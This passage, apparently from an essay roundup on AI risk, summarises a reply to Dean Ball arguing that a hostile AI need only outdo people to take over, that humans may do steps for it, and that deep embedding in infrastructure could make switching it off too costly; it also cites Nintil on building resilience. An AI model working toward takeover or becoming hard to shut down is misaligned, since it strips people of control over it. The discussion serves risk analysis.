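This room could shrink well before any conflict. *What if superintelligence is just weak?* responds to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who thinks a hostile AI would probably fail because taking over the world involves too many difficult steps. It replies that an AI would only need to be better than people, not all-powerful, and that people may take many of those steps for it. It quotes Ball's prediction that AI will become so embedded in infrastructure and large organisations that life without it will be hard to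 imagine. If that happens, switching an AI off could do more damage than people were willing to accept, much as the Prussians were unwilling to give up Berlin.

People can still partly choose how much room they have. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that the odds in a confrontation between people and AI are not fixed, and that making the world more resilient might be easier than making every AI safe. Austria made a similar choice when it kept its officers and sergeants on the rolls after 1809, four years before it knew how it would use them.
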